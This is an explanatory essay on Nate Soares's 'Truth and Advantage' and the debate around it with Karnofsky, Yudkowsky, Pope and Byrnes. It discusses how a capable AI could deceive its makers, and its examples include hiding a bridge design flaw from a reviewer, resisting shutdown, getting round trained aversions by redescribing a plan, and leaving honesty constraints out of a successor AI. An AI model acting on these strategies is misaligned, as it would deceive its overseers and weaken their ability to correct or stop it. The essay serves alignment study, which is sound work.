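# Nate Soares's "Truth and Advantage": why an AI may notice and use what its makers want it to ignore

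## Background: Karnofsky's essay and the sharp left turn

*Truth and Advantage* is a short essay on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Nate Soares published it on 22 March 2023 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI. He argues that an AI that is good at finding and using truths will be hard to keep away from the particular truths its makers want it to ignore. His main example is the fact that deceiving its makers would sometimes help the AI with its task. The essay responds to a draft by Holden Karnofsky. It is easier to follow alongside two texts from 2022, one by Soares and one by his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, on why an AI's skills might carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do.

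Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI, and later shifted its focus to the risks of such a system. Soares joined in 2014, became executive director in 2015 and is now president, according to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of a later book by the two men. Karnofsky came to the subject as a funder who co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, one of the largest philanthropic backers of work on AI risk. He now works at the AI company Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page.

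In late 2022, Karnofsky was sharing drafts of a series on AI risk for his blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky (2023) recalls in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* that Soares read them and told him he had left out one of the key difficulties. The two debated this at length on Slack, and Karnofsky wrote a summary that they revised until both were reasonably happy with it. By then the discussion had moved to matters Karnofsky thought were somewhat beside his point, and little of it reached his published essay. Soares still published his original comments, a few months late and barely edited, and apologized for responding to a draft that nobody else could see.

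### The basic terms

Researchers use "capabilities" to mean what an AI system can do, whatever its goals, and "alignment" to mean how closely its goals match what its makers intend. A poorly aligned system can be as capable as a well-aligned one.

Developers do not write either of these into a modern AI by hand. They start with a neural network, a large web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, at first random. The network attempts a task, and a program measures the error and changes each connection slightly in whichever direction makes the error smaller. Training repeats this step a huge number of times, a method called gradient descent. Karnofsky writes in the Cold Takes version of his essay that the system becomes good at the task and nobody really knows how or why.

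So developers have to judge an AI largely by watching what it does, and they can only watch it in the situations they have thought to try. A skill or habit "generalises" if it keeps working in situations unlike those of training. A "distribution shift" is a difference between the situations an AI was trained on and those it later faces.

### Four ways a safety test can mislead

Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* begins with car crash tests, which let engineers predict fairly well what would happen on the road. Karnofsky wishes AI safety worked the same way, and gives four reasons why it may not.

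Karnofsky names the first problem after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, but turned out to have run a sophisticated doping operation. If developers change their training method and then catch an AI in fewer lies, the AI may have become more honest, or it may have become better at lying or at judging when they would catch it.

In King Lear, two of Lear's daughters flatter him while he is deciding their fate and show their contempt once they rule. The King Lear problem is that an AI might likewise behave well for as long as people can modify it or shut it down, and there is no clean way to test what it would do once they no longer can. Karnofsky calls this change in power arguably the most inconvenient distribution shift possible.

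His third difficulty, the lab mice problem, was that the AI systems of the time were too weak to deceive and manipulate their supervisors in the way that worried him, so studying them was like doing human medicine with only mice to experiment on. He expected this problem to pass, though perhaps when companies were already rushing to deploy the stronger systems.

The last problem, which Karnofsky calls the "first contact" problem, is that nobody has any experience with AI far beyond human ability, and methods that worked on human-like systems could fail on it without anyone noticing.

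Soares refers to these four problems by their names in Karnofsky's draft, of which only King Lear and lab mice survive in the published essay. "Blindfolded basketball" is very probably first contact. Soares describes it as facing totally new dynamics, and mentions AIs that coordinate robustly or exploit weaknesses in the human brain. Karnofsky's list of superhuman abilities similarly opens with coordination and with knowing exactly which words will make people comply. "Auto mechanic" may be the Armstrong problem, the only one left. From Soares's remarks, it seems to concern people's inability to tell what is going on inside the AI, which is close to the Armstrong problem, but the match is a guess because no mechanic appears in the published text. Soares thought that none of the four covered the difficulty he had in mind.

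### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

MIRI's *July 2022 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2022) listed both of the older texts. Yudkowsky's is "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", from June 2022. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can master any subject a person can. One entry in Yudkowsky's list contrasts how training affects beliefs with how it affects goals. Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes the passage at length in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the whole dispute.

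Yudkowsky observes that questions about what the world is like, and about which actions have which effects, have something like a single answer. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes. If a network has learned a false boiling point for water, it will mispredict every measurement that depends on that figure. Each misprediction counts as an error, and gradient descent shifts the network towards the truth. The same happens to a faulty way of forming beliefs, because it also produces bad predictions. The correction fits easily with everything else the network has got right.

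Goals have no single answer of this kind, since many different ones are consistent. Suppose developers train an assistant to help customers and score it by the customers' ratings. One network ends up aiming to help, and another aiming for high ratings. As long as real help is the surest way to a high rating in every training case, the two behave alike and earn the same score, so gradient descent does not favour either. They behave differently only later, when the second network meets a customer whom a lie would please more. By then the training that might have corrected it is over. Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities will generalise further than alignment once they begin to generalise far.

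The contrast is less sharp than the slogan suggests. Gradient descent corrects only errors that turn up in training, so a false belief about something absent from the training data survives as easily as a bad goal. Yudkowsky's case therefore rests mostly on his point about how a system forms beliefs. A good method of finding things out can be applied to a new subject, which supplies fresh evidence. An AI that tries a plan in an unfamiliar setting will learn from the result whether the plan succeeded, but not whether it was worth carrying out.

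### The sharp left turn and the case of evolution

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, based a forecast on the same conclusion. He expects that a team will at some point train an AI whose capabilities generalise so well that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He expects its alignment to prove shallow at the same point. He calls this the "sharp left turn". It could happen without the AI rewriting itself, if the AI gained the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack.

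He illustrates it with an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in video games and simulations, and find them easy to direct. They successfully train the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and to answer moral questions correctly. Then one system goes through the sharp left turn. In the new domains, it still avoids wishful thinking but no longer accepts shutdown, and it begins to deceive the staff where that is useful.

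On this view, good behaviour before the turn is weak evidence about behaviour after it, which makes the forecast hard to test. Soares acknowledged that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late, because most of the advance evidence he expected was already available. He called this an inconvenient property of his model. His argument therefore depends heavily on past cases, and he had only one.

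Soares's example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes for their inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success at passing on their genes, including through relatives. The apes could not reason about fitness, so they evolved hunger and a desire for sex instead. Humans can reason about it, but people who understand the theory still eat and have sex for pleasure rather than for the sake of their genes, and humans have invented condoms. In Soares's terms, human capabilities generalised far enough to reach the Moon, but the "alignment" of humans with what evolution selected for did not generalise.

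Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy for both capabilities and alignment. On capabilities, he argues that humans advanced abruptly because culture removed a bottleneck in passing on what they learned. An animal learns all its life, but nearly all of that learning dies with it; only genes pass to the next generation. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation, while the genome updates once. If culture preserved even one part in ten thousand of that learning, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. Pope sees no comparable bottleneck in AI, because developers already put most of their computing power into one large training run and do not discard the result after each small adjustment. He still thinks AI could improve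 very fast, for instance by doing AI research, but for reasons that evolution doesn't help explain.

Pope's second point is about the condom example. The human story would be an example of failed generalisation only if one trained system had met new situations and gone wrong. But each person's brain learns afresh from the surroundings that person grows up in, so no brain was trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Pope calls ancestral and modern humans different "training runs", and it is no surprise that different training produces different behaviour.

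The post won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, which prompted Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, to publish *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. Mowshowitz thought it quite a leap to go from explaining one episode of human history to ruling out evolution as evidence for anything. By that standard, he says, we would have to reject most arguments from past cases. He has a point about "no evidence", which is a very strong phrase, but his complaint does not repair the analogy. Anyone who argues from condoms to neural networks still has to name a mechanism that the two cases share, and Pope has given good reasons to doubt the obvious candidates.

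### The claim without the analogy

In the same essay, Soares also offered a mechanism that does not depend on the example of apes. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, and those lessons share a simple logical structure, just as every sum about bags of apples relies on arithmetic. Training therefore draws systems towards good thinking from many directions. This structure does not determine which goals the thinking serves, and Soares knows of nothing similar that draws an AI's objectives towards the ones people would choose. Good thinking also leads a system to convergent instrumental subgoals, which are aims that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. These subgoals conflict directly with a trained willingness to let the operators switch it off.

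One early commenter on the essay accepted its logical structure but suggested that an AI might become a superhuman scientist well before it pursued goals coherently enough to resist shutdown, even if both abilities have the same root. The commenter compared this to matter and energy, which are fundamentally the same thing, though learning to harness vast amounts of energy has not enabled anyone to manufacture matter by the ton. As it stands, the well argument does not address this objection, because it gives only the direction of development and not how quickly each ability would develop.

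Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to yield detailed lessons, but he keeps the contrast between beliefs and goals. He argues that knowledge grows when someone generates ideas, selects the ones that hold up, and builds on them. This works in any orderly universe because there is endless evidence about whether an idea is true or a plan works. There is no comparable evidence about whether an outcome is good. He adds that anyone who builds knowledge this way also creates their own distribution shift, which the slogan about reality hitting back leaves out. For example, people invented ice cream and hormonal birth control, which were not options in the ancestral environment.

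Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago, gives it drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain, and tests it in Africa. She returns in 2025 to find her creatures playing video games and taking drugs to suppress their appetite. The designer corresponds to an AI developer and a lifetime of learning corresponds to a training run, so the story avoids the mismatch that Pope complained of. It is weak evidence, and Byrnes concedes that Ev would be delighted or appalled depending on the goal she is given. But it shows how a designer could get every drive right for the test environment and still be astonished by the later results.

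This argument is much weaker than the 2022 forecast. It doesn't require the turn to be sharp, and Byrnes himself expects a transition more gradual than a single training run. It also doesn't show that an AI's goals will go wrong. Developers can check those goals through their feedback, and a firm enough disposition to do what developers intend might hold up in situations they never imagined. Pope and others expect alignment to generalise very well. The remaining claim is that, in situations the developers' checks don't cover, a capable AI can still discover that its beliefs are false but has no similar way to discover that its goals differ from the ones its makers intended.

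In *Truth and Advantage*, Soares uses only half of that contrast, the idea that a capable system finds things out easily, and applies it to facts that the system's makers would prefer it not to find. Pope's objection hardly applies to this half, and Soares does not mention evolution in the essay.

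## The argument of the post, step by step

In his post for MIRI, Soares is mainly concerned with the fact that deception sometimes works, which he treats as a fact about the world, not a trait of the AI. Suppose an AI has to get a bridge design approved by Friday, and the design has a flaw that would take a month to fix. If the reviewer would reject the design on seeing the flaw, then hiding it would get the approval on time. This is true whether or not the AI is scrupulous, and an honest human engineer in the same position would know it too. Soares calls the approval a local objective, meaning whatever the AI is trying to achieve in the task at hand. He defines an advantage as a fact that the AI could use to achieve such an objective better.

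Soares sees three options for makers who want the AI to be honest anyway. They can make the fact false, so that deceiving them wouldn't help the AI. They can keep the AI from noticing the fact. Or they can let it notice but keep it from acting on what it knows.

In one sentence, Soares dismisses the idea of making the fact false as "alignment-complete". The term is modeled on computer science, where an efficient solution to one "complete" problem would solve every other problem in its class. In the bridge example, the makers would need an AI that doesn't count an approval won by concealment as a success. They would need the same in every other task, including tasks nobody has thought of yet, and an AI like that would already have the aims they intended. Soares doesn't discuss changing the world instead of the AI, for example by inspecting every design so closely that concealment never succeeds.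 That would work as long as the inspectors were better at finding flaws than the AI was at hiding them, but he is worried about AIs that see more than their operators do.

The other two options conflict with the AI's competence. Soares writes, "Half of intelligence is the art of teasing out truths from cryptic hints," and says the other half is doing the same with advantages.

### Hiding the shape of the Earth

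To show how hard it is to hide a fact, Soares imagines trying to train an AI never to find out that the Earth is round. Flat-Earth writings are enough to fool a weak AI. A stronger one might repeat the calculation of Eratosthenes, the Greek scholar who measured the Earth in the third century BC. Carman and Evans describe the calculation in *The Two Earths of Eratosthenes* (2015), using the account of a later astronomy writer, Cleomedes.

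At noon on the summer solstice, the sun is directly over Syene, in southern Egypt, so an upright rod there casts no shadow. In Alexandria, which Eratosthenes took to lie due north, a rod does cast a shadow at that moment, and the shadow shows that the sun is one fiftieth of a circle, or 7.2 degrees, from the vertical. If the sun is so distant that its rays reach both cities in parallel, the whole angle comes from the curve of the ground between them. The distance from Syene to Alexandria is therefore one fiftieth of the Earth's circumference. The cities were 5,000 stades apart (a stade was a Greek unit of somewhat under 200 metres), so the circumference is 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 stades.

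Each tool in this calculation is harmless on its own. The AI would also need trigonometry to design a roof, an understanding of shadows to interpret photographs, and a map with distances to plan deliveries. The last tool is the habit of applying knowledge from one subject to another. The makers can't train any of these out of the AI without making it unfit for the work they built it to do.

Soares slightly overstates what the two shadows prove. He has the AI deduce both the Earth's roundness and its size from them, but Eratosthenes assumed the roundness. The same shadows fit a flat Earth with a nearby sun, about 40,000 stades above Syene (5,000 divided by the tangent of 7.2 degrees). The Huainanzi, a Chinese collection of essays from about 120 BC, uses shadows in much this way to work out the height of the sky. So an AI trained on flat-Earth writings could explain the shadows away, but its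 explanation would conflict with other observations. A sun that close would look smaller in the late afternoon than at noon, and it would never set. At noon on the solstice, 20,000 stades north of Syene, it would be about 27 degrees from the vertical, compared with about 29 on a round Earth. This illustrates Soares's remark that lies are contagious and truths are tangled together. To keep believing in a flat Earth, the AI would need other false beliefs, such as a nearby sun, and those lead to wrong predictions of their own.

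Keeping the AI away from shadows wouldn't help much either. Soares expects an AI with one path blocked to find another, and ancient estimates of the Earth's size from the stars support him. Carman and Evans describe what may be the remains of an older measurement of this kind. The head of the constellation Draco passes directly over Lysimachia, near the Hellespont, and Cancer passes over Syene. The constellations are one fifteenth of a circle apart and the cities are 20,000 stades apart, which would make the Earth's circumference 300,000 stades. The figures are crude, but Cleomedes used them to argue against a flat Earth. The philosopher Posidonius later used the star Canopus for his own estimate, since it sits on the horizon at Rhodes and 7.5 degrees above it at Alexandria.

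### Gradual training and sudden conclusions

Soares argues that developers may get no chance to catch the belief while it is still forming. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so they might expect a period when the AI only faintly suspects that the Earth is round and training could discourage the suspicion. Soares replies, "The smoothness doesn't have to occur along the most convenient dimension." In his example, the earlier stages were clumsy trigonometry, a clumsy grasp of shadows and an unfinished map, not a weak belief about the Earth. Once those parts are good enough, the AI can put them together all at once.

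A rough calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the inference takes four skills and succeeds only when all four work. If each skill works half the time, independently of the others, the AI reaches the conclusion in one attempt out of sixteen. If each works nine times in ten, the AI reaches it in about two attempts out of three. That is about ten times as often, even though each skill's reliability has less than doubled.

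The same figures suggest a limit to Soares's reply. At a rate of one in sixteen, developers who tested often enough and knew which conclusion to look for would see early cases. They would be less likely to see them if the AI had no occasion to attempt the inference until after its release, and Soares expects it to come across some trace of the truth in deployment. Developers who did see an early case couldn't remove its causes, which are the four skills. They could only penalise the conclusion, which would give the AI a trained aversion (a learned tendency to avoid a thought or an act). Soares calls this a "flinch".

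### When a trained aversion fails to apply

A fallback is to let the AI know that the Earth is round, as long as it never uses the knowledge. Soares thinks this is worth trying if someone has a way to do it. But he complains that people who retreat to this position tend to then propose a task that requires that knowledge. He compares them to someone who wants an AI to ignore the shape of the Earth and also to put satellites into geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation. In practice, this might mean asking an AI for research its makers can't do themselves, which takes the same skill at spotting advantages that they hope it will never use against them.

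He also thinks that an aversion to something depends on how one sees it. Paul Tibbets flew the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima in 1945, and he had named it Enola Gay after his mother. Soares writes that she probably taught him not to hurt people, and that few people could bring themselves to commit a hundred thousand murders directly. He thinks Tibbets could still drop the bomb because an aversion that would have been overwhelming face to face did not take hold when the killing was more remote.

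The example can be read another way. Many parents forbid murder but accept killing in war, and if Tibbets's mother did, his aversion worked exactly as she taught it. Anyone who had tested him only in peacetime would have been just as surprised. But the remedy would be different, because better teaching can remove an exception from a lesson, while it is less clear how teaching could help with an aversion that fails whenever its owner finds a new way to describe the act.

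Soares discusses that second possibility in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), which he had published a day earlier. He argues that an AI deceives its operators because deception would in fact serve its objectives and because it is good at using all kinds of helpful facts. Deceptiveness, on his view, is not a simple property of the AI's thoughts. He illustrates this with a story, which he calls fanciful and unlikely, about an AI that has learned to suppress deceptive thoughts but still arrives at a deceptive plan by combining ordinary problem-solving habits. He expects real AIs to think quite differently, but he argues that any set of mental tools good enough for hard problems will combine in some way that the AI's makers didn't want.

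Developers can train an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts without making it much worse at its tasks. But an AI can also arrive at deception through general skills, such as looking at a problem from a new angle or carrying a solution from one field to another, and training it not to use those would severely impair it. Soares mentions an extreme case, in which an AI decides that it isn't clever enough for a task and writes a second AI to do it. The first AI's aversion to deception may not stop it from failing to copy that aversion into the second, because the omission is not itself a deceptive act.

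Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, commented on a draft. He asked why the nearest plan that the aversions didn't block would be so exotic rather than far more mundane. Soares agreed that this was a fine question but did not settle it. If mundane evasions come first, developers will see them in weak systems and have time to learn from them. Otherwise, weak systems will look honest, which Soares warns would be poor evidence about stronger ones. Xu also thought that most people who want honest AI would train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, not just penalise deception. Soares expected the same problem with that approach, because an AI can understand its own reasoning without caring to report it.

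*Deep Deceptiveness* offers two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI for which deception really isn't useful, so that however hard it thought about deceiving its operators, it would correctly decide not to. Or they could ensure that it never combines its habits of thought in a way that lets it notice and exploit the usefulness of deception. Soares doesn't call the second impossible, but he thinks it takes a far deeper understanding of the AI's mind than people expect when they propose to penalise visible deception and hope for the best. Developers would probably also need to approve the subjects the AI thinks about, and have it raise an alarm whenever a clever new combination of ideas made success look much more likely. A large staff would then have to review the alarms.

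### Why better tests would not be enough

Soares goes through the four difficulties in Karnofsky's draft and finds that none of them covers this one. It isn't "auto mechanic", because operators might be able to tell the moment an AI starts to believe the Earth is round and still be unable to prevent it. It isn't "King Lear", because the AI just kept collecting tools until it uncovered the truth, and wasn't waiting for the operators to stop watching. It isn't "lab mice", because Soares expects researchers to demonstrate the process in weak systems, and he guessed in 2023 that ChatGPT would already be enough. It isn't "blindfolded basketball", because it doesn't require the unfamiliar powers behind that difficulty, although unfamiliarity would make it harder to deal with.

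Unlike Karnofsky's difficulties, Soares's problem would remain even if every test gave the right answer. Developers who could read an AI's beliefs perfectly might learn that it had noticed how useful it would be to deceive them. They could stop it in time, which would be very valuable, but they would then have to do without the AI or find a way to restrain it. Soares expects people to mistake his problem for Karnofsky's. He imagines observers who watch the young Tibbets nurse an injured sparrow, declare him incapable of murder, and then blame the limits of their tests after Hiroshima.

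Soares describes the general problem as deploying an "X-doer" in a situation where doing X would be very bad. Here X is finding truths and taking advantage of them, and deception is only one of the results the makers don't want. They could instead build a machine that does something else, Y, that would be good however thoroughly the machine did it. His candidate for Y is, roughly, pursuing humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He considers this implausibly difficult and says nobody should attempt it on the first try.

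Otherwise the makers have to keep the X-doer and get it to overlook particular truths and advantages, while it finds many others that they can't see. It would have to keep overlooking those particular ones even after inventing new methods of discovery. Soares allows for an exception if an AI too narrow to need much ability to find truths and advantages could still do something decisive about the wider danger.

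### Are advantages like truths?

Soares makes a stronger case that it is hard to hide facts from an AI than that it is hard to stop the AI from using them. He argues for the second by analogy with the first, claiming "without much defense" that keeping an AI from using the advantages it knows about will be hard for much the same reasons as keeping it from noticing relevant truths.

Yudkowsky had used an early form of the analogy in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He was writing about "corrigible" AI, which lets its operators correct it or switch it off. He compared making a highly capable AI corrigible to getting a system that has learned the common structure of arithmetic to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. He thought training might make this work on familiar problems, but that it was incredibly likely to break on new ones.

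Both versions overlook that an advantage exists only relative to a goal, whereas the sum is 444 and the evidence shows the Earth is round whatever anyone wants. Suppose two AIs both know that hiding the flaw would get the bridge approved. One wants approval by any means, and the other wants the reviewer to approve the design while knowing what is wrong with it. They agree on every fact, but only the first has a use for concealment. However clever the second becomes, and however many ways it examines the problem, it won't discover that concealment serves its goal, because concealment would keep the reviewer from knowing about the flaw.

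Soares's wording allows for this, since he says only that deception helps with "various local-objectives". But it means that his three options are less separate than they look. Keeping an AI from using the fact is hard only if its goals still favour deception, so if its makers have given it goals that deception can't serve, they don't also need to restrain it.

The analogy is stronger when the AI's goals favour deception and only an aversion prevents it. Suppose the aversion covers 99 out of every 100 ways of describing a deceptive plan. An AI that tries a hundred independent descriptions has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that the aversion doesn't cover. These figures are again invented, and the result depends on the AI continuing to look. But a plan the AI finds this way still serves its goals, just as a truth it reaches by an unexpected route is still true.

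Because of convergent instrumental subgoals, even an AI with an ordinary goal can gain from hiding a plan that its operators would stop. Training can make this worse because it may treat a missed advantage as an error, much like a false belief. If developers reward results, an AI that passes up a useful deception scores lower than one that deceives without being caught, so gradient descent favours the deceptive AI. Developers can penalise the lies they catch, but this doesn't remove the reward for the lies they miss.

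### What the 2022 claim adds

*Truth and Advantage* argues that if deception would serve a capable AI's goals, its makers will find it hard to stop the AI from noticing this and acting on it. Soares says little about why deception would serve those goals, beyond remarking that making deception useless is as hard as alignment itself. The claim that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad values comes from the 2022 texts, not from this post.

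The older texts supply the missing part of the argument, which is that deception will sometimes serve an AI's goals if nothing in training reliably draws those goals towards the ones its makers intend. In 2022 Soares also expected an AI to lose trained restraints, such as accepting shutdown, as it grew more intelligent, much as a person stops making their earlier mistakes in sums after learning arithmetic properly. The 2023 post describes how an AI could get around a trained aversion without losing it, by pursuing the same advantage in a way that the aversion doesn't cover.

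A reader can accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks training usually produces the intended goals has little reason to worry about the post's argument about deception, but should still give up on keeping inconvenient facts from a capable AI. Soares is arguing against people who think the goals will often come out wrong but trained aversions will hold anyway.

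## Replies: can a trained aversion hold, and does alignment reach further?

Karnofsky thought a trained aversion might hold if developers trained the AI gently enough. To find out why Soares disagreed, he proposed a hypothetical training method he considered close to the safe end of the range. He published the result, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, in March 2023, shortly before *Truth and Advantage* came out.

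Soares and Karnofsky agreed that an AI is dangerous if it has the power to overcome humanity, pursues convergent instrumental subgoals such as gaining resources, and doesn't reliably avoid what Karnofsky calls "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions", such as releasing a bioweapon. An AI could reliably avoid such actions without sharing human values in general or accepting shutdown in every conceivable situation.

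They also agreed that rewarding an AI for impressive results that people couldn't achieve themselves is a bad way to train it. This pushes the AI towards the subgoals. Since overseers can penalise only what they notice, it also teaches the AI to avoid whatever looks dangerous to someone who can still punish it. Karnofsky thought there might be better methods that still produced an AI able to make real progress on alignment, but Soares saw a deep tension between that usefulness and safety.

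### Imitating Alice

In Karnofsky's test case, developers train a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to predict text. He assumes that this alone gives it the raw ability to replace today's best alignment researchers. The developers then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning, in which they reward the behaviour they want, to make it act exactly as one particular researcher would, whom the summary calls Alice. Alice pursues some of the subgoals herself, but she would never release a bioweapon, so both men accepted that a perfect imitation of her would be safe. With so few rewards, the developers have few chances to teach the wrong lesson.

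If a method this simple had at least a 20 per cent chance of producing safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think humanity might just get lucky, because more realistic methods share its main features. At 10 per cent or less, he would think developers needed a major advance. Soares was about 85 per cent confident that the model would learn the subgoals well before it reliably avoided obviously dangerous actions.

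He reasons that a model learning to predict Alice first picks up easy regularities, such as that her favourite colour is blue, or that when she finishes examining one neuron she starts on another. These don't help once Alice has decoded every neuron and has to work out what to do next. To predict her then, the model needs her habits of asking what the work is for, gathering knowledge that may be useful later, and clearing obstacles. Without them it would do something that only looked like research, such as decoding the first neuron again. These habits are small-scale versions of the subgoals, and the training text is full of examples of people using them.

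The same text is a poorer guide to Alice's decency. The model will learn that she wouldn't murder someone for money to spend on research. But a person who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't either, because murder would be a bad way to pursue that goal. Many motives fit Alice's ordinary behaviour equally well. They would lead to different behaviour only in situations she has never faced, for example when the model has reflected at length on its own aims or has found a way to conquer the world.

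Soares expects a model in those situations to correct a faulty habit for gaining knowledge or options, because it will notice that it isn't making progress. It would get no such signal about a faulty version of Alice's restraint. Restraint also blocks plans that would otherwise work, so a way around it would help with almost any goal.

The paperclip example is less troubling than it first looks, because Alice's private notes, and what people like her do when nobody is watching, are harder for a model to explain if it takes her for a schemer than if it takes her at her word. Soares replied that the model needn't think she is scheming all the time. It could treat her as a little inconsistent, make a small mistake about what she would want if she became consistent, and conclude that she is selfish underneath. He called his example blatant and implausible, and meant it only to show the kind of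 mistake a model might make. How likely such mistakes are remains a matter of judgement.

Karnofsky had two doubts. First, avoiding obviously dangerous actions might be easy enough to teach with a realistic amount of training. Second, alignment research might not require the far-reaching reflection that Soares pictured, in which case an AI could do it very well while remaining "dumb in many ways". He thought the second doubt might matter more, because an AI that never reflects its way into strange situations never has its restraint tested in them.

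Soares said his confidence came from playing a game in his head. One player describes how the AI might go wrong after training, the other names a training example that would have corrected the fault, and they continue until one of them has to suggest something far-fetched. He admitted this was probably a frustrating answer, since the players are making everything up and can't easily agree on whose suggestions were more far-fetched. Karnofsky accepted that someone who had thought about it in more detail might reasonably be 70 per cent confident, but he didn't trust that Soares had thought about it as well as Soares believed. Karnofsky also thought that several machine learning researchers understood the intuition and rejected it, though he was far from sure of that.

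A later review beneath the summary sides mostly with Soares. The reviewer points out that Karnofsky's hopes depend on the imitation being imperfect. A very accurate copy of a person would take drastic action in whatever circumstances that person would, and plenty of people would abuse unlimited power. There may be no level of accuracy at which a copy is both useful and safe. This is a fair challenge to the premise both men had accepted, but it applies less to a well-chosen Alice than to people in general.

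### What would change their minds

Karnofsky thought Soares should change his mind if AIs did really useful alignment research after training much like that of early 2023, while some of them still seemed silly in important ways and showed little sign of reflecting on their goals. He suggested that the research would be useful enough if an AI was the main contributor to a paper about as impressive as the 20th percentile of a list he gave. The list included recent work by Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He argued that such papers would be surprising under Soares's theory, though he didn't claim they would be enough to save anyone. Soares was less hopeful of a clear signal, because he considers a lot of admired alignment work obviously hopeless.

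A paper that met this standard would now be weaker evidence than Karnofsky intended. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, which is closer to the results-based training both men considered dangerous than to ten episodes of imitating Alice. Soares could say that an AI trained this way has already acquired the subgoals but hasn't yet met the situations in which its restraint would fail.

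Karnofsky said he would move towards Soares's view if AIs were often lead authors on work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced no alignment research of the kind he had listed. The more AI achieves in other sciences, the more a shortage of good AI-led alignment papers should count against his view.

Byrnes objects to the plan behind the test. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* he accepts that AI tools might make alignment researchers, say, 50 per cent more productive. But he thinks an AI that could multiply their output by ten, or replace them, would have to develop new ideas on its own, and so would be the kind of AI they are trying to make safe. He calls relying on its help a chicken-and-egg error.

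### An AI that wants to be honest

*Truth and Advantage* itself drew little discussion. One reader of Soares's post on the Alignment Forum found it essentially impossible to imagine a general AI that never noticed the Earth was round. The reader would rather build only narrow systems than try to give a general AI reliably false beliefs about deception.

Some readers of *Deep Deceptiveness* were more hopeful. Byrnes commented that the AI in Soares's story was doomed from the start to reach a deceptive plan despite its block on deceptive thoughts. It wanted its biology project to succeed but had only a reflex against deception, so it applied all its intelligence to the project and none to being honest. He thought that an AI with an equally strong desire to be honest, which it endorsed on reflection, would search its own plans for anything misleading and be pleased to find and remove it.

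Another commenter suggested a check that marks down both deceptive plans and plans for getting around the check. The commenter compared this to a firm whose owners refuse to break certain rules. Somebody proposes turning the business problem into an abstract puzzle, letting a computer search for the answer, and hiring contractors to carry it out. The owners see this as a way around their rules and reject it unless they can verify that the contractors won't break them either. An AI might similarly translate each plan back into plain terms and ask whether it deceives anyone, however it arrived at the plan.

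This does answer the version of Soares's argument in which an AI keeps redescribing a plan until its aversion no longer applies. The AI has no motive to look for such a description and would have reason to distrust one it came across. Defenders of Soares replied that a fixed check would eventually fall behind a mind that kept inventing new ways to think. They said the check would have to improve along with the AI and use its full intelligence, and by then the developers would have given the AI its own goal of being honest. That is Soares's option of making it false that deception would help the AI, so he and Byrnes largely agree on what would work but disagree about whether anyone can produce it.

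One defender argued that a desire for honesty would first have to survive the AI's own reflection. Early training rewards success at a task and penalises thoughts that match some crude description of deception, so the AI starts with a goal and an aversion to certain thoughts. As it becomes able to examine itself, it notices that it keeps cutting those thoughts short and finds out why. It could then decide that it wants to be honest, but the defender thought it more likely to treat the aversion as an obstacle to its goal.

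Byrnes asked why the goal should have the advantage, since each desire gets in the way of the other. He gave the example of an agent that values its situation at log(A) + log(B), where A and B measure how far it has achieved two different aims. If each aim advances in proportion to the effort it receives, this value is highest when the agent splits its effort equally, and falls without limit as either share approaches zero. The agent would refuse to rewrite itself to want only A, because B would then drop to zero. So an agent can have two competing desires and keep both after thinking it over. Byrnes didn't claim to know whether training would produce such an agent.

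The defender's best reason for expecting an imbalance was that "invent this technology" describes a definite target, whereas "don't deceive" rules out a huge and irregular range of acts. Somebody objected that AI has learned to write poetry, which has no neat definition either. But a slightly odd idea of deception leaves gaps in an AI's honesty, whereas a slightly odd idea of poetry leads only to a few odd poems. The gaps are a serious problem if the AI wants to exploit them and a smaller one if, as Byrnes imagined, it is trying to close them, although even a sincere AI can't close a gap it doesn't recognise.

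Byrnes was not defending punishment as the way to get there. If an AI finds thoughts of deception unpleasant, it will also find it unpleasant to ask whether a plan is deceptive, much as people avoid asking how their own plans might fail. Punishment may also teach the AI only to avoid getting caught. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a later post, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that developers care about not being deceived, which takes more than a model that isn't trying to deceive them, and it proposes specifying the model's goals much more firmly instead of training against deceptive thoughts.

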